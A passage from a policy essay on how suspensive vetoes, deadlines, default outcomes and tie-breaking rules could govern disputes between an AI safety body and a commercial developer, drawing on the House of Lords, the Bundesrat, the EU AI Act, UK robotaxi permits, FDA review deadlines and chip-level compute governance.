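The inequality changes if the delay might end in a permanent refusal. Let *q* be the chance that a reviewer confirms S's refusal and bars the release. C should then accept a change that costs less than V[1 − (1 − q)δ^T]. With a six-month review and an even chance of losing, a company that loses 5% a month would pay up to about €30 million, and one that loses 1% a month would pay up to about €25 million. Review therefore gives S influence over companies that lose little from delay, whereas an expiring veto gives it little influence over them. S's influence also depends on the quality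 of its case, because C has little to fear from a refusal that a competent reviewer would obviously lift. The same formula applies to an override by majority vote, with *q* as the chance that C can't get the votes.

### The House of Lords

The Lords could once block a bill outright. After they rejected the Liberal government's "People's Budget" in 1909, the Parliament Act 1911 replaced this power with the power to delay bills for up to two years, according to the Institute for Government. Labour cut the maximum delay to one year in 1949 because it feared that the Lords would reject its bill to nationalise the iron and steel industry, as UK Parliament's *Parliament Act 1949* explains. The Lords can delay *money bills*, which deal only with taxes and public spending, for up to one month.

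To override the Lords, the House of Commons must pass the bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its first main debate on the bill (the second reading) in the first session and its final vote in the second. Because the year starts at that debate rather than at the Lords' refusal, the time the Lords spend considering the bill counts towards the delay, and they gain nothing by considering it slowly. The bill must also be essentially the same both times, apart from updates for the passage of time and amendments the Lords have made. Without that condition, the Commons could wait out a refusal of one bill and then pass a different one.

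According to New World Encyclopedia's *Parliament Acts*, the Commons has used this procedure to pass legislation on only seven occasions since 1911:

- the Government of Ireland Act 1914, which would have given Ireland its own parliament;
- the Welsh Church Act 1914, which ended the Church of England's official status in Wales;
- the Parliament Act 1949 itself;
- the War Crimes Act 1991;
- the European Parliamentary Elections Act 1999;
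- the Sexual Offences (Amendment) Act 2000, which equalised the age of consent for gay men;
- the Hunting Act 2004, which banned hunting foxes with dogs.

Governments often compromise with the Lords instead of overriding them, so the short list understates the Lords' influence. Labour's iron and steel bill became law in November 1949 with the Lords' agreement, after the government postponed taking over the companies until after the next general election. In 1977 another Labour government got its bill to nationalise aircraft makers and shipbuilders past the Lords after dropping ship repairers from it. In both cases the government made a limited concession to avoid a further wait, as the inequality predicts, though ministers also had legal and electoral reasons to compromise.

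The Lords can also hold out for too much. During the dispute over hunting, the Commons offered to postpone the start of the ban. The Lords wouldn't accept the ban at all, so the bill passed without their consent and hunters didn't get the extra time. Opponents then challenged the validity of the 1949 Act in court and lost in 2005. UK Parliament describes the case in a library note.

A delay can become almost an absolute veto if circumstances change before it ends. The Government of Ireland Act was delayed for the full two years, and by the time it became law in September 1914, the First World War had begun. Parliament suspended it at once, and it never took effect. Without the delay, Ireland might have had its own parliament before the war.

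Two details of the British procedure would be useful in rules for AI. First, an Act passed over the Lords' refusal must open with special wording that shows this, as the Hansard Society notes in its guide to the procedure. If C waits out S's refusal, hospitals should likewise get a notice that the safety body objected and why. Some would decide not to buy, which would give S influence even over a company willing to wait out the delay.

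The Commons used the override of 1911 to pass the Act of 1949, which made the override easier. A company that can change its safety rules by the same procedure that overrides a refusal can likewise shorten the next delay while it waits out the current one. Changes to the veto should therefore need S's agreement.

### The Bundesrat

German federal law gives the Bundesrat an absolute veto over some bills and a suspensive veto over others, depending on the bill's subject. A *consent bill*, usually one that affects the states' finances or administration, fails unless the Bundesrat agrees to it. The Bundesrat can object to any other bill, but the Bundestag, the elected chamber, can override the objection.

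The majority needed to override an objection depends on the size of the majority that raised it, according to the Bundestag's parliamentary handbook (2026). If an ordinary majority of the Bundesrat objects, a majority of all Bundestag members can override it. If two-thirds of the Bundesrat object, the override needs two-thirds of the Bundestag members present, and those votes must also be a majority of all members. A matching rule like this, which Schuett and his co-authors also suggested for ethics boards, gives S a reason to build wide agreement among its members before it objects.

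The Bundesrat must take the dispute to a *mediation committee* before it can object. The committee has 16 members from each chamber, and the Bundesrat's members don't have to follow their state governments' instructions while they serve on it. It meets in private, and if it proposes changes to the bill, the Bundestag must vote again. If the Bundesrat is still not satisfied after mediation, it has two weeks to object.

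Mediation is common when different parties control the chambers. In the 2002 to 2005 term, which had 400 bills, the committee received 100 referrals, 90 of them from the Bundesrat, according to the Bundestag's *Statistik der Gesetzgebung* (2006). For much of that term, states run entirely by opposition parties held 41 of the Bundesrat's 69 votes, enough to object but five short of a two-thirds majority. The Bundesrat went on to object to 22 bills, and the Bundestag overrode every objection.

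Between 1990 and 2025, the Bundesrat objected to 53 bills, of which only five failed, but when it refused consent to bills that required it, 40 failed and 67 became law anyway, many of them after mediation. These figures probably understate the effect of objections, the weaker veto, because they don't count bills that the government changed in mediation to avoid an objection.

The Bundesrat hasn't raised an objection since 2013, probably because most states now have coalitions that include parties from both the government and the opposition in the Bundestag, and such coalitions tend to abstain. The Bundesrat acts only if a majority of all its votes is in favour, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. Abstentions therefore make it harder to pass a bill that needs the Bundesrat's consent, and harder to object to any other bill. Absent or undecided members of a safety committee would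 have the same two effects under the same voting rule.

In 2006 Germany reduced the number of bills that need the Bundesrat's consent. Until then, a federal law that told the states how to administer it generally needed that consent. Under the reform, the federal parliament can usually pass such rules alone. In return for giving up this part of their veto, the states each gained the right to replace those rules with their own.

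| Parliamentary term | Share of laws that needed consent |
|---|---|
| 1994–1998 | 59.2% |
| 1998–2002 | 54.8% |
| 2002–2005 | 50.6% |
| 2005–2009 (reform took effect in 2006) | 41.8% |
| 2009–2013 | 38.3% |
| 2013–2017 | 35.8% |
| 2017–2021 | 37.8% |
| 2021–2025 | 34.7% |

The share was already falling before the reform, so the reform can't explain the whole drop. The figures also give a minor technical law the same weight as a tax overhaul. If the laws that no longer needed consent were mostly ones nobody disputed, the reform did less to prevent deadlock than it appears from the table.

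Governments can also avoid the stronger veto by splitting a bill. The coalition that introduced civil partnerships for same-sex couples in 2001 put the parts that needed the Bundesrat's consent into a separate bill. The Bundesrat blocked that bill, but the main law took effect without its agreement. A company could split the hospital agent's release in the same way, which is another reason to have someone other than the applicant classify it.

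### Restrictions under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a suspensive veto for systems already on sale. The *market surveillance authority*, the national body that checks products on the market, must assess whether an AI system complies with the Act if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system doesn't comply, the company has at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*.

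If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. The other authorities then have three months to object. If neither they nor the Commission objects, the restriction counts as justified, a form of deemed consent that favours safety, and the other countries must take appropriate restrictive measures too.

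An objection sends the case to the European Commission, which consults the authority and the company. Under *Article 81*, the Commission must decide whether the restriction is justified within six months of the original notification, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves it only three months. If the Commission upholds the restriction, every member state must act against the system; otherwise, the country that imposed the restriction must withdraw it.

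| Stage | Ordinary case | Prohibited AI practice | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the system | Up to 15 working days | Up to 15 working days | The system may still be on sale |
| Other authorities may object | 3 months from notification | 30 days from notification | Restricted in one country, generally still available elsewhere |
| Commission decides | 6 months from notification | 60 days from notification | The same, unless other countries impose their own restrictions |

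The Act provides no default outcome if the Commission's decision is late. The national restriction would presumably stay in force, since nothing in Article 81 lifts it automatically.

The company can't trigger the Commission's review. It can put its case to the national authority and go to court, but the review begins only if another authority objects or the Commission considers the restriction contrary to EU law. If neither happens within three months, a ban in one country could spread to the whole Union.

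At first, though, the restriction costs the company only its sales in one country. Suppose the hospital agent earns €2 million a month in Europe, a fifth of that in the country that restricts it. Six months of restriction would cost €2.4 million, far less than the €8 million for the pharmacists, so the delay alone wouldn't persuade C to hire them. The national authority's leverage comes from the chance that the Commission will uphold the restriction and close the whole European market.

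Article 80 extends the procedure to systems that their providers have wrongly classified as not high-risk. This partly prevents companies from choosing their regulator by how they describe their products.

### What changed in 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed which systems Articles 79 to 81 of the Act cover in practice, though its amendments left the articles themselves unchanged. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

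A national authority that is worried about one of these systems, such as a chatbot from one of the big laboratories, no longer has a suspensive veto, because it can't restrict the system under the Act. It can instead send the AI Office a reasoned request to act. The Office has up to four months to report whether it will, and the system can stay on sale in the meantime. Before the Office restricts such a system, it must notify the national authority concerned but doesn't need its agreement.

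Exceptions cover certain systems used in areas such as infrastructure, policing, finance and the courts, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The hospital agent would probably count as a medical device and so remain with the national authorities.

The procedure also has little to enforce yet. It has applied since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but it requires a breach of the Act, and the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that these duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a regulator worried about the agent's doses for children would have to rely mainly on medical device law. An agent already on sale by August 2028 would stay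 outside the new duties unless its design later changed significantly.

No national authority appears to have used Article 79 by early December 2026. The first formal enforcement came instead from the AI Office, which sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

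The first national case may well concern "nudification" apps, which create fake nude images of real people. A ban on AI systems that make such images without consent took effect on December 2, and national authorities share enforcement with the AI Office, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Because the practice is prohibited, the shorter limits of 30 and 60 days would apply. A small app maker could probably relaunch under a new name within that time.

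### When a delay becomes a final refusal

A year's delay to a law is tolerable because the law may stay in force for decades. AI models are replaced much sooner. OpenAI, for example, had planned to release a successor to Astra in October 2026. If a national restriction on Astra had gone to the Commission that September, the Commission's deadline would have fallen in March 2027, months after the successor's planned release.

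A delay amounts to an absolute veto when the system's remaining value no longer covers the cost of launching it. How soon this happens depends on how much of that value comes from being ahead of rivals. Suppose, again with invented figures, that rivals catch up after four months. If a fifth of the hospital agent's €48 million depends on its lead, a six-month delay eliminates that fifth, or €9.6 million. If the rest loses 1% a month, the total loss is almost €12 million. That's enough to make C pay for the pharmacists, but the agent is still well worth releasing after the delay.

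For a general chatbot worth the same amount, perhaps four-fifths of the value would depend on the lead. The same delay would destroy about €39 million and leave €9 million. If the launch cost €10 million, the company would cancel it. So a six-month suspensive veto could be a bargaining tool in hospitals, where contracts last for years, but amount to a final refusal for chatbots.

Frequent releases can also weaken the veto. If S's refusal covers only one version, C can abandon that version and submit the next. The British requirement that the bill stay the same fits poorly here, because nobody wants C to release a year-old model just to satisfy the procedure. A better rule would attach the refusal to the fault. If S objected because the agent misjudges doses for children, both the objection and the delay already served should carry over to later versions until tests show that C has fixed the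 problem.

### Too weak and too strong

The main argument against suspensive vetoes is that they're too weak when the harm is irreversible. The inequality includes the cost of the change, the value of the release and the length of the delay, but not the number of people the system might kill, so S's influence depends on C's finances rather than on the danger. A company that loses 1% a month would wait out the six months and release the agent without the pharmacists, even if they might save a hundred children. A company that loses 10% a month might agree to a €20 million change that saves nobody.

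A delay protects people if someone uses the time well. Testers can finish their work, hospitals can train staff, and software companies can repair flaws that a new model would help attackers find. But if nothing changes in the meantime, the harm starts six months later. This matters most when a company plans to publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because no reviewer can get them back once people have copied them.

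The British rules make an exception for a danger of this sort. The Lords keep their absolute veto over any bill to extend a Parliament beyond five years, as UK Parliament notes. Otherwise, a Commons majority could put off an election it might lose. AI rules could similarly give S an absolute veto over publishing a dangerous model's weights and a suspensive one over extending the agent to more hospital wards. A death from a wrong dose can't be undone, but the hospital can switch the agent off after the first one.

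Companies object that in a fast market even a short delay gives too much power to the body with the suspensive veto. That body can demand almost anything from a company that can't wait long, including changes unrelated to safety. A large company with other products can budget for a six-month delay, but a start-up with five months of cash has to accept the body's terms or close. Article 46 of the AI Act allows provisional use of some systems for exceptional public reasons, which don't include a company's financial trouble.

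Shortening every delay would help the start-up but leave S with almost no influence over patient companies. It would be better to limit what S can do during the delay. S should have to name the change that would end its objection, and it shouldn't be able to add demands later unless it has new evidence. A reviewer could dismiss a plainly weak objection within a couple of weeks and keep the full six months for difficult ones. As in Britain, the clock should start when C submits its complete file, so that a slow first review uses up part of S's own delay.

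S could also allow a small supervised pilot during the delay, perhaps on adult wards with a pharmacist checking every order. The start-up would earn some income, and S would get data from the system in use. Under an absolute veto, a pilot can leave C stuck at a narrow release, but a suspensive veto expires, so accepting a pilot would be less risky for C.

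## Deadlines and defaults: what happens when a body is silent or no one agrees

A suspensive veto begins when S, the safety body, refuses a deployment, and the rules determine how long the refusal lasts. But S may not answer at all. Its reviewers may have too much work or disagree among themselves, or they may have noticed that by staying silent they can keep the hospital agent off the wards indefinitely without having to defend a refusal. A deadline helps only if the rules also specify what happens when it passes.

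### Who has to persuade whom

The default outcome matters even when the bodies reach a decision, because each compares any offer with what it would get by holding out. On the ten-step scale of releases, S's ideal is 3, while C, the commercial body, has an ideal of 9. The table shows how four defaults affect their bargaining.

| If the bodies reach no decision | Release under the default | Other releases both would accept | Who has to persuade whom |
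|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays off | 0 | Above 0, below 6 | C has to persuade S |
| C's proposal goes ahead | 9 | None | S has to persuade C |
| The existing state continues | 5, for example | None | Whoever wants a change has to persuade the other |
| A pre-agreed minimum applies | 2, for example | Above 2, below 4 | Mostly C has to persuade S, who is already close to its ideal |

If the agent stays off without an agreement, C has to offer S something S prefers to no release. If C's proposal goes ahead without an agreement, S has to persuade C to give up an outcome C is happy with.

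The pre-agreed minimum is the least familiar of these rules. The bodies negotiate it before either knows which of them will later want to hold out. For the hospital agent, the minimum could be a small supervised pilot.

The rules can treat silence and disagreement differently. If silence counts as consent but a reasoned refusal still stops the release, S keeps its veto as long as it objects in time. This puts the burden of acting on S but doesn't give C the final say. Treating silence as consent doesn't always favour release, since under the EU AI Act it can confirm a national restriction.

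### Britain's six weeks

Britain uses deemed consent for driverless taxis. Under section 85 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a company needs a permit from a national authority, which for taxi-like services in England is the Secretary of State for Transport. If the service would need a taxi or minicab licence with a human driver, the Secretary of State can't grant the permit without the consent of the licensing authority in every area where the service may run. In London that authority is Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport agency. Section 86 gives the bodies that control local bus franchises a similar veto over some bus-like services.

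A licensing authority has six weeks to answer a request. If it doesn't answer in that time, or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. The six weeks include the day of the request, so for a request made on Monday, December 7, 2026, the last day would be Sunday, January 17, 2027.

Deemed consent makes most sense for a service that crosses several boundaries. Suppose a route runs through ten districts, and each has an 80% chance of answering on time. The chance of all ten doing so is only about 11%. If silence counted as refusal, most such applications would fail or stall even if no district objected. Under deemed consent, only a district that objects can block the service.

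A local authority must answer a permit application with a plain yes or no, according to *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), the UK government's guidance for local authorities. An authority that wants a smaller fleet or different pick-up points has to negotiate these before it receives the formal request. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs the scheme for the Secretary of State, then sends the authority the application as it stands. If the authority refuses, the application ends. The law provides no specific right of appeal, though an applicant can try the authority's complaints procedures, and a court could presumably review an unlawful refusal.

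Another national body, the Vehicle Certification Agency, judges whether the car can drive itself safely, so local authorities don't have to. But the question isn't reserved to the agency, because the Act sets no criteria for consent and the guidance only relieves authorities of the duty to assess the vehicle. An authority that distrusted the national assessment could refuse consent on that ground and say so in writing.

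Under section 87, the Secretary of State must consult any traffic authorities and emergency services (police, fire and ambulance) likely to be substantially affected, but doesn't need their agreement.

The rules for existing services are better balanced than the yes-or-no answer suggests. If a company wants to add vehicles, the local authority must consent again. If the Secretary of State wants to restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit, DVSA must notify the authority and consider its response, but can act without its consent. Expanding a service therefore takes two approvals while restricting it takes only one, which avoids the problem of a commercial body being able to block a recall.

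### London, where the clock hasn't started

Lightwood (2026), in the ministerial statement *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, announced the detailed regulations to Parliament on April 23, and the scheme opened on May 15. London's first robotaxi service didn't use the scheme. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber and Wayve, a British self-driving software company, began carrying paying passengers on September 3 in cars with ordinary private-hire licences from Transport for London. A licensed driver must sit at the wheel and stay legally responsible, even while the software drives. To remove the driver, the companies will need separate approval from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, according to LBC's *Fleet of London self-driving 'robotaxis' given minicab licences*.

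The older route has the opposite default. TfL issues private-hire licences itself, so an operator has no licence until TfL acts. This route was still the quicker way to start a service, because the cars could run with a driver.

Accounts of the new scheme's progress conflict. In July techUK, a trade association for technology companies, wrote that TfL was considering applications for pilots. But Wright (2026), in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*, reported in mid-October that none of the three prospective operators had formally applied to DVSA. techUK may have meant the informal talks that come first. In November Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reported that driverless services in London still had neither a DVSA permit nor guidelines from TfL. So far, no licensing authority appears to have given or refused consent under the Act,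 or let the six weeks run out.

An authority can delay an application without missing the deadline, because the talks before the formal request have no time limit. TfL has promised guidance on what it will expect from operators but hasn't said when it will publish it. A company could apply before then, and TfL would have six weeks to respond once DVSA asked for its consent. But a refusal would end the application with no specific right of appeal, so a sensible company waits for the guidance.

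TfL complains that its veto ends once it gives consent. Its strategy director, Christine Calderato, told the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, that TfL can't put conditions on a permit it doesn't issue. She added that "we have no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", according to Wright.

The London Assembly Transport Committee concluded in October, in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), that the government should hand the licensing power to TfL. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the committee wants TfL to issue and withdraw permits and limit fleet sizes once the full regulations take effect, which is planned for 2027. The committee wasn't persuaded that London should welcome the services. It doubted that safety results from American cities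 would carry over to London's roads, and it had commissioned a poll in which 42% of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29% supported them. Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses* reports that the mayor also wants a cap on the number of robotaxis, and wants TfL to have more than the power to approve or refuse them.

techUK, an industry group, disagreed in its reply to the committee. It argued that vehicles already face an exacting national safety assessment, and that local consent works best when aligned with the national framework. If every city set its own technical standards, companies would have to satisfy dozens of regulators on the same question.

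Giving TfL the whole licence would remove the divided veto, at least over passenger services in London. A smaller change would let a consenting authority attach a few kinds of conditions, such as a fleet limit or a duty to share data, for DVSA to enforce. TfL can already achieve part of this by consenting only to a small fleet. The company then has to come back for every expansion, and TfL can refuse if the company has broken its promises. This gives TfL little leverage over a company that is content to stay small, but a small fleet is less likely to cause congestion.

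### Deadlines and mistakes

A deadline can also make the decision worse. The best-known evidence comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's reviews, and in return the FDA aims to finish most of them within a set time, initially six months for priority drugs and twelve for others. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug still can't go on sale. But the FDA depends on the fees, and Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, so the FDA has a reason to avoid missing deadlines.

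In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks just before review deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, counting the safety problems that emerged once patients were taking them.

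| Later problem | Odds ratio, last two months against other times | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means the odds of withdrawal were five and a half times as high. The intervals are very wide because regulators and companies withdraw few drugs, so a handful of cases can change the estimate a lot.

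Clark Nardinelli, an economist at the FDA, and two colleagues disputed the study in a letter to the journal that July. They objected to errors in the data and said that the FDA's own analysis didn't support the finding. Carpenter's team corrected the data in reply and defended their main conclusion. The odds ratios above predate that correction, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In 2012 Carpenter and three other colleagues published a study with more data in the American Journal of Political Science. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

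Difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and also cause more trouble after approval, even if nobody rushes. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after a missed deadline should do at least as badly as those approved just before it. The 2012 paper's data on the FDA's advisory committees also suggest that deadlines cut into the last stage of deliberation, which is one way haste might do harm.

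For the hospital agent, the length of the deadline probably matters less than what S can do when it is about to run out of time. The FDA can refuse a drug or ask the company for more evidence, but reviewers who have nearly finished will be tempted to approve. If silence counts as consent, S is under even more pressure and may protect itself by refusing hastily. That is safer for patients, but C gets a worse answer than a slower review would have given.

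### A year to certify a dam

For decades, American states have worked around a deadline after which they are deemed to consent. Under section 401 of the Clean Water Act, anyone who needs a federal licence for a project that may discharge into rivers or other protected waters must first get the state to certify that the water will meet state standards. If the state refuses, the federal agency can't grant the licence. The state can also attach conditions that become part of the federal licence, a power TfL lacks. But if the state "fails or refuses to act" within a reasonable time, and at most one year, it loses the power to block that application or attach conditions to it.

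A year is often too short to study a large dam, especially when state law requires a separate environmental review. States and companies got around the limit by having the company withdraw its request shortly before the year ended and resubmit it, often as a one-page letter. Everyone treated this as the start of a new year. Companies usually agreed because the state would otherwise have refused the request.

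PacifiCorp, an electricity company, did this for years with its dams on the Klamath River in Oregon and California. Its federal licence expired in 2006. In 2010 it signed an agreement with the two states and others that put off the new licence while they arranged to remove several of the dams. The company withdrew and resubmitted its requests each year so that the states would not lose their say. The dams kept running on annual extensions of the old licence, under its environmental terms.

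The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation lies downstream, hadn't signed the agreement. It asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses the dams, to rule that the states had run out of time, but FERC declined. In *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. FERC* (2019), a federal appeals court sided with the tribe, holding that a state can't extend its one-year deadline by agreeing with the company to withdraw and resubmit the same request. The court noted that 27 of the 43 licence applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, and that four of these had waited more than ten years.

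The environmental regulator's delay protected the old dams rather than the river, because the default during the delay was to leave things as they were. The two parties who could have ended the delay both preferred it, and it harmed the tribe. If a deadline protects the public as well as the applicant, the applicant shouldn't be able to waive it.

The ruling made the workaround riskier without making the states faster. California began to refuse requests before the year was up, without prejudice to a new application. In *Turlock Irrigation District v. FERC* (2022), the same court allowed this because refusing a request counts as acting on it. Two other appeals courts have since read the Hoopa decision narrowly. They rejected FERC's findings that states had lost their right to decide, because FERC lacked good evidence that the state and the company had arranged the resubmission together.

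This kind of refusal is a little better than a resubmission, because the state has to take responsibility for it and the company can challenge it. But it is often only a request for more time. The British requirement for written reasons could easily lead to the same kind of delay, since an authority can meet the six-week deadline with a letter saying it has not yet seen enough evidence. The Act doesn't set a standard for the reasons.

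It would be more honest to allow S one extension of fixed length and require it to publish its reasons and list the evidence it still needs. There could be no second extension, even if C agreed to it. A new deadline is fair if C changes the agent, but resubmitting the same file should not start one.

### A fallback for chips

The most ambitious proposals for a pre-agreed minimum would govern AI through the chips it runs on. These proposals began with a simpler idea called *multiparty control*. As *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it, chips would start a large training run (the process that creates a model) only if several parties had all approved it with digital signatures that nobody else can forge. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several proposals have converged on this goal.

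The run doesn't start unless every party signs. The 2024 paper acknowledges that this could give each party with a veto enormous power. The parties would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and some of the details would be trade secrets.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes requiring signatures on the rules instead of on individual runs. A small group of major states, the *approvers*, would sign a set of rules, and the chips would check jobs against them. For instance, the rules might forbid training above a certain size unless the model passes safety checks. Any approver could veto a change to the rules.

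Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, because otherwise users could avoid stricter rules by never installing them. If no new rules arrived in time, the chips would lock.

The expiry date shifts bargaining power between the approvers. While the old rules remain in force, a new restriction needs every approver's signature, so the approver most willing to take risks can block it. As the expiry date approaches, the approver that would suffer least from a shutdown gains the advantage and can demand concessions on unrelated matters in return for its signature.

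One remedy is to let some of the approvers extend the old rules. If an extension needs only one signature, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules, secretly extend the old ones, and keep using them in some of its data centres. If it needs a majority of three approvers, any two can force concessions from the third.

The other remedy is a *baseline ruleset* that the chips would revert to when the current rules expire. It would allow any computation on a sufficiently small cluster of chips, and perhaps the continued use of models the approvers had already confirmed to be safe. The proposal compares it to a bill of rights, because later rules couldn't take these uses away. A hospital could keep using an approved model while governments argued about the next set of rules, and no approver could threaten to shut down everyone's chips. States might also accept majority voting on new rules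 more readily, since the baseline would limit how much a state could lose by being outvoted.

Major states might still refuse. The baseline would block most research on frontier models, so a state that led in AI would risk having its rivals freeze its research for as long as they liked. The baseline could therefore favor states that are behind. Such a state might even prefer it to any deal, and the leader would then have to offer concessions to get it to sign.

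A second fear is that one state could secretly find a way around the controls on its own chips, then refuse to sign new rules, leaving every other state on the baseline. This would do less damage than a complete shutdown, but it could still give the cheating state a decisive lead, and that possibility alone might keep other states from joining.

The baseline's permanence also causes problems. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that if someone found a security flaw in the fallback version, nobody could patch it without the users' cooperation. A computation that is harmless today might also become dangerous as researchers learn to do more with the same number of chips. Letting the approvers tighten the baseline would fix this, but it would also let them take away what the baseline was meant to protect.

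Most of these difficulties are smaller when both bodies are in the same country. S and C can agree on a minimum release for the hospital agent and review it every year, and a court can enforce it. The remaining risk is that the minimum suits one body too well for it to negotiate. If the minimum is 3, for example, S already has its ideal and no reason to discuss a wider release. A minimum that satisfies neither body gives both a reason to keep negotiating, but it must still be safe.

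### Which default for which release

Suppose S misses its deadline for deciding whether the agent may run in more hospitals, and needs another *w* months to reach the right answer. Let *u* be the chance that the agent is unsound, *G* the monthly benefit of a sound agent, and *L* the monthly harm from an unsound one. Let *t* be the number of months an unsound agent would run before somebody noticed and stopped it. On average, letting the agent run does less damage than keeping it off if

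u · L · t < (1 − u) · G · w.

Suppose a sound agent would prevent ten deaths a year, an unsound one would cause sixty, and one agent in ten is unsound. If S needs three more months and somebody would notice a fault within two, letting the agent run would cause one death on average (0.1 × 5 deaths a month × 2 months), while keeping it off would fail to prevent about 2.3. At least on these invented figures, silence should therefore count as approval for a release that C can quickly reverse.

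Now suppose C wants to publish the model's weights. Nobody could recall them, so an unsound version would go on killing people at the same rate for ten years. Publishing would cause 60 deaths on average, so silence from S should count as a refusal. This holds even if S isn't especially wise or careful, because C can't undo the release if S eventually refuses.

The best argument against deemed consent for reversible releases is that a body without enough staff to answer a letter probably can't notice a fault either. Once the agent is on sale, S may close the file. If a fault then goes unnoticed for five months, letting the agent run loses 2.5 lives, more than holding it back would. C may also learn to submit its doubtful versions when S is busiest. If a fifth of the agents that get through by silence are unsound, letting them run has no advantage even if the harm is limited to two months.

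I would therefore allow deemed consent only for extensions of a use that S has already approved, and make the consent temporary. It could lapse after six months unless S confirmed it, and S should be able to end it at any time without anyone else's agreement. C would have to report errors from the first day. A company that objects to these terms can't claim that the release is easy to reverse.

Updates fall between the two cases. The natural default is to keep the existing version running, since S has already judged it and the hospital staff know how it behaves. But the existing version may be the dangerous one. If the update corrects doses for children and S doesn't answer, the default leaves the error in place, much as the delay on the Klamath left the old dams in place. C should be able to switch off the faulty function without waiting for S, even if it can't yet install the update.

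The rule that silence means no also has a serious drawback, because it lets S stop a release for years without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. Nobody at S will face an inquiry over patients who died because a good system never arrived, though those deaths are irreversible too. If a drug-discovery model would save thousands of people a year, refusing to answer is a grave decision.

This is a reason to keep the deadline even where silence can't count as consent. S would have to publish a reasoned answer by a fixed date. If it missed the date, the case would pass to another body that could decide it, and the weights would stay unpublished in the meantime. C would still get a decision, and nobody would make an irreversible release merely because an office was understaffed.

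## Tie-breaking and escalation: who decides when the bodies disagree

A case can need a tie-breaker even if S, the safety body, answers on time, because C, the commercial body, may not accept the answer. The choice of tie-breaker also affects many disputes that never reach it, because both bodies negotiate knowing who will decide if they can't agree.

### The main devices

| Device | How it produces a decision | Who gains if the disagreement persists |
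|---|---|---|
| Casting vote | The chair's vote decides when the others split evenly | The body that chose the chair |
| Falling majority | A decision first needs a large majority and later a smaller one | A group with enough votes for the second threshold but not the first |
| Wider committee | More bodies join and vote | The side with more allies among the newcomers |
| Neutral expert | An outsider rules on the evidence | The side with the better evidence, or the side that exaggerates more if the expert splits the difference |
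| Higher authority | A minister, president or chief executive rules | The side closer to that person's aims |

With only two bodies, a casting vote gives one of them the decision. If C's chair holds it, S can argue against the hospital agent but can't stop it. A wider committee avoids this, but the added members may know little about doses for children and may vote with whichever body they need a favour from. A minister can weigh safety against cost and answer to the public for the decision, but will probably read only a two-page summary rather than the full file.

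Many organisations use these devices in sequence, so a dispute goes to an expert or a committee first and reaches the minister only if somebody appeals.

### Why the expected winner won't compromise

On the ten-step scale of releases, S's ideal is 3 and C's is 9. Suppose the tie-breaker will choose one of these, and let π be the chance that it chooses 9. The average result of holding out is then 3 + 6π. The delay from holding out is as bad for S as moving *s* steps from its ideal, and as bad for C as moving *c* steps. If neither body minds risk, S will accept any compromise below 3 + 6π + *s*, and C will accept any compromise above 3 + 6π − *c*.

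Suppose each body would concede half a step to avoid delay. If the tie-breaker is equally likely to side with either, both will accept anything between 5.5 and 6.5. If C has a 90% chance of winning, the range rises to between 7.9 and 8.9. If C is certain to win, it will accept nothing below 8.5, so S can get at most half a step.

The bodies may also disagree about who would win before the tie-breaker. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, S will accept nothing above 5.3 and C nothing below 6.7, so the case goes to the tie-breaker even though both would save time by settling. Publishing past rulings helps because it brings their estimates closer together.

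A tie-breaking expert who usually splits the difference gives both bodies a reason to exaggerate, because each gains half a step for every step it adds to its demand. The rules could instead require the expert to choose one of the two final proposals unchanged. Suppose S proposes 3 and C expects the expert to think 5 is right. C would lose with 9 but win with anything between 3 and 7, so it has a reason to moderate its proposal. American baseball has settled salary disputes this way since the 1970s, and most players and clubs agree on a figure before the hearing. The danger in using this method for safety decisions is that both proposals may be bad.

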